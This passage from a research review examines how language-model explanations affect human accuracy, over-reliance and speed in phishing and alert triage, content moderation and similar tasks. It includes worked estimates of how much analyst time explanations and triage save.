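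Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, let non-experts question a language model while they worked. With this assistant, the F1 score rose from 0.81 to 0.84 for 34 people judging emails, and from 0.65 to 0.77 for 24 people judging network records. With its help, both groups also did better than the assistant alone, which scored 0.75 on emails and 0.67 on network records. Each person judged only two or three cases with help, and those judging network records always did the assisted cases last, so practice may account for part of their gain.

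*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, in content moderation. EU law requires platforms to let users report illegal posts and explain why they are illegal. In the experiment, 450 people in Germany reported posts and chose the law each one broke. One group had no AI help, one saw a single law suggested by an AI with a reason, and one saw AI arguments for and against several laws. When the AI favoured the wrong law, 46% of people with the single suggestion still chose correctly, compared with 74% of those who saw both sides. When the AI was right, the figures were 87% and 82%, a difference that could be due to chance.

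Going by these averages, the single suggestion produces more correct reports only if the AI is right more than about 86% of the time. People who saw the single suggestion were also faster, with a median of 204 seconds compared with 236. But the group that saw both sides had no preselected answer, so the benefit may have come from removing the recommendation rather than adding arguments. Neither kind of help improved the reasons people wrote in their reports.

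One kind of explanation helped professional moderators work faster in a 2024 study, *Explainability and Hate Speech*. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues had 25 Snapchat moderators judge 2,400 posts each. A third of the posts came with no explanation, a third with the text of the rule they supposedly broke, and a third with the offending words highlighted and labelled, for example as the target of an insult. Highlighting saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%, while the text of the rule saved no time. Neither significantly changed accuracy. Most moderators (84%) preferred the highlights, which came from human annotations and so were better than models could produce at the time.

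### Does a fluent reason persuade more than a bare label?

Explanations can lead people to accept wrong verdicts they would otherwise have rejected, a problem called over-reliance. This was a central concern in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), an interview study of 25 people who work in security operations.

The most direct test comes from outside security. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted incomes or students' grades. Some saw only GPT-4o's prediction, while others also saw a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Accuracy was about the same in all groups. People who saw the neutral explanation followed the prediction significantly more often than those who saw no explanation. In an exploratory analysis, explanations increased agreement with wrong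 predictions at least as much as with right ones.

Confident wording also seems to matter. In Tariq and colleagues' phishing task, the odds that people followed the assistant's advice were nearly five times as high when it stated its verdict in definite terms. *Critical or Compliant?*, a 2025 study of flawed reasoning traces, found that people's trust mostly reflected whether they agreed with the verdict, and they often kept trusting a trace when they missed its errors.

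Other results suggest that the danger of overtrust is smaller or depends on the reader. Marusich and colleagues' extremely persuasive explanations didn't increase agreement further, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language suspicious. Their paper also cites an experiment in which users found stories based on SHAP more convincing than the SHAP output in 93% of cases, yet agreed with the model's decisions no more often. The Snapchat moderators were as accurate as usual even when the highlights were wrong. Tariq and colleagues' participants corrected 28 wrong answers after good advice and changed eight right answers to wrong ones after bad advice. They ignored good advice in another 14 cases, so they trusted the assistant too little more often than too much.

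Answers without explanations can mislead people too. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people who saw a language model's answer without reasons or sources agreed with it 78% of the time when it was wrong. The researchers picked hard questions on which wrong answers looked plausible, so the figure is a poor guide to ordinary use. Still, it shows that removing the explanation wouldn't make readers reject wrong verdicts.

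The results are probably mixed because some readers can check an explanation and others can't. A moderator who knows the policy can see at once whether a highlighted phrase breaks it, but someone unfamiliar with network traffic can't judge a paragraph about an unusual port. Professional experience doesn't fully prevent mistakes, since the analysts in Bono's trial also accepted wrong "not malicious" verdicts.

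### A thousand alerts a day

Suppose a security team receives 1,000 alerts a day, of which 20 are real attacks. If an analyst spends 30 seconds reading the explanation for each alert, the task takes eight hours and 20 minutes, which is more than one working day, and 98% of that time is spent on false alarms. Analysts who see this many false alarms develop alert fatigue and may overlook real attacks. *CORTEX* (2025) reports that security teams often receive far more alerts than this, tens of thousands a day.

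Explanations save labour only if they replace slower work. If investigating an alert takes three minutes, all 1,000 take 50 hours. Let q be the share of alerts that the analyst can close after reading the explanation. The average time per alert is then

30 + (1 − q) × 180 seconds

Suppose analysts review 1,000 alerts at 180 seconds each, for a total of 50 hours. If they first spend 30 seconds reading an explanation, and this lets them close a fraction q of the alerts without further review, the average time per alert is 30 + 180(1 − q) seconds. This is less than 180 seconds only if q is greater than one sixth. With q at one half, the total falls to 33 hours and 20 minutes. But if an analyst can dismiss a typical false alarm in ten seconds by recognising the sender, spending 30 seconds on an explanation always makes the work slower. Closing an alert early also saves nothing if the explanation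 is inaccurate and the attack was real.

Length matters for the same reason. Someone reading 240 words a minute can read 120 words in 30 seconds, but a 500-token reasoning trace has roughly 375 words and takes about a minute and a half. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) described long traces as repetitive and hard to follow. The Snapchat moderators' highlights added almost nothing to read, and saving 1.34 seconds per post would save 22 minutes over 1,000 posts.

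Having an agent decide which alerts analysts need to see saves much more time than showing them its verdicts and reasons. Bono estimated that analysts with an agent could find 6.5 times as many phishing emails per minute if they skipped the emails it had cleared. About 83% of the gain came from skipping those emails, and 17% from seeing the agent's verdicts and reasons.

Suppose a triage model clears 940 of the 1,000 alerts and passes on 60, including 18 of the 20 real attacks. The other two attacks are among the cleared alerts. Reading the explanations for the 60 alerts takes half an hour, and reading those for the cleared alerts would take nearly eight more hours. If analysts accepted 46% of the wrong clearances, as in Bono's trial, they would still miss about one of the two attacks. Checking 100 cleared alerts at random would have only a 20% chance of including either attack.

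The model may catch fewer than the assumed 18 of 20. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 judged 97.1% of the alerts in one dataset correctly but found only four of the five real attacks.

Explanatory text can also save analysts from writing it themselves. According to the survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), the 149 novices in Microsoft's 2023 trial of its security assistant were 26% faster overall and 46% better at summarising incidents with it. Like Bono's trial, this was a company's evaluation of its own product.

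### Different explanations for different readers

People ask different questions depending on the task. Nearly half of the questions in Tariq and colleagues' phishing study asked for a verdict. Those judging network records mostly wanted the data analysed, and only one asked for a simple classification. The 2026 survey also describes how 45 security analysts used GPT-4 over ten months. Their most common request, at 31%, was for help understanding commands. An analyst who wants to know what a command does needs an accurate account of the command, whether or not that account is faithful to the detector.

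Several designers have proposed explanations for particular roles. Saleh (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) using LLMs in Network Packet Analysis*, built a system that explains each detection in four versions, for people who work in compliance, software development, IT management or security analysis. The abstract reports a 5.5% hallucination rate in the text but mentions no test with any of these readers.

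Rajhans recommends prose explanations for junior analysts, with counterfactuals if they need more, and confidence displays with counterfactuals for senior analysts. This advice is questionable because the same study found that novices trusted prose too readily. They may find prose the easiest style to read but also the hardest to question. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), which tested people making decisions about tutoring, similarly found that novices followed the AI more than experts did. This made the novices more accurate overall but led them into mistakes when the AI was wrong.

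To test whether tailoring explanations works, researchers would have to show each group both the explanations written for it and those written for another group, and include some cases where the classifier's verdict is wrong. If junior analysts rejected more wrong verdicts with the counterfactuals meant for senior analysts than with the prose meant for juniors, the recommendation should change, even if they liked the prose better.
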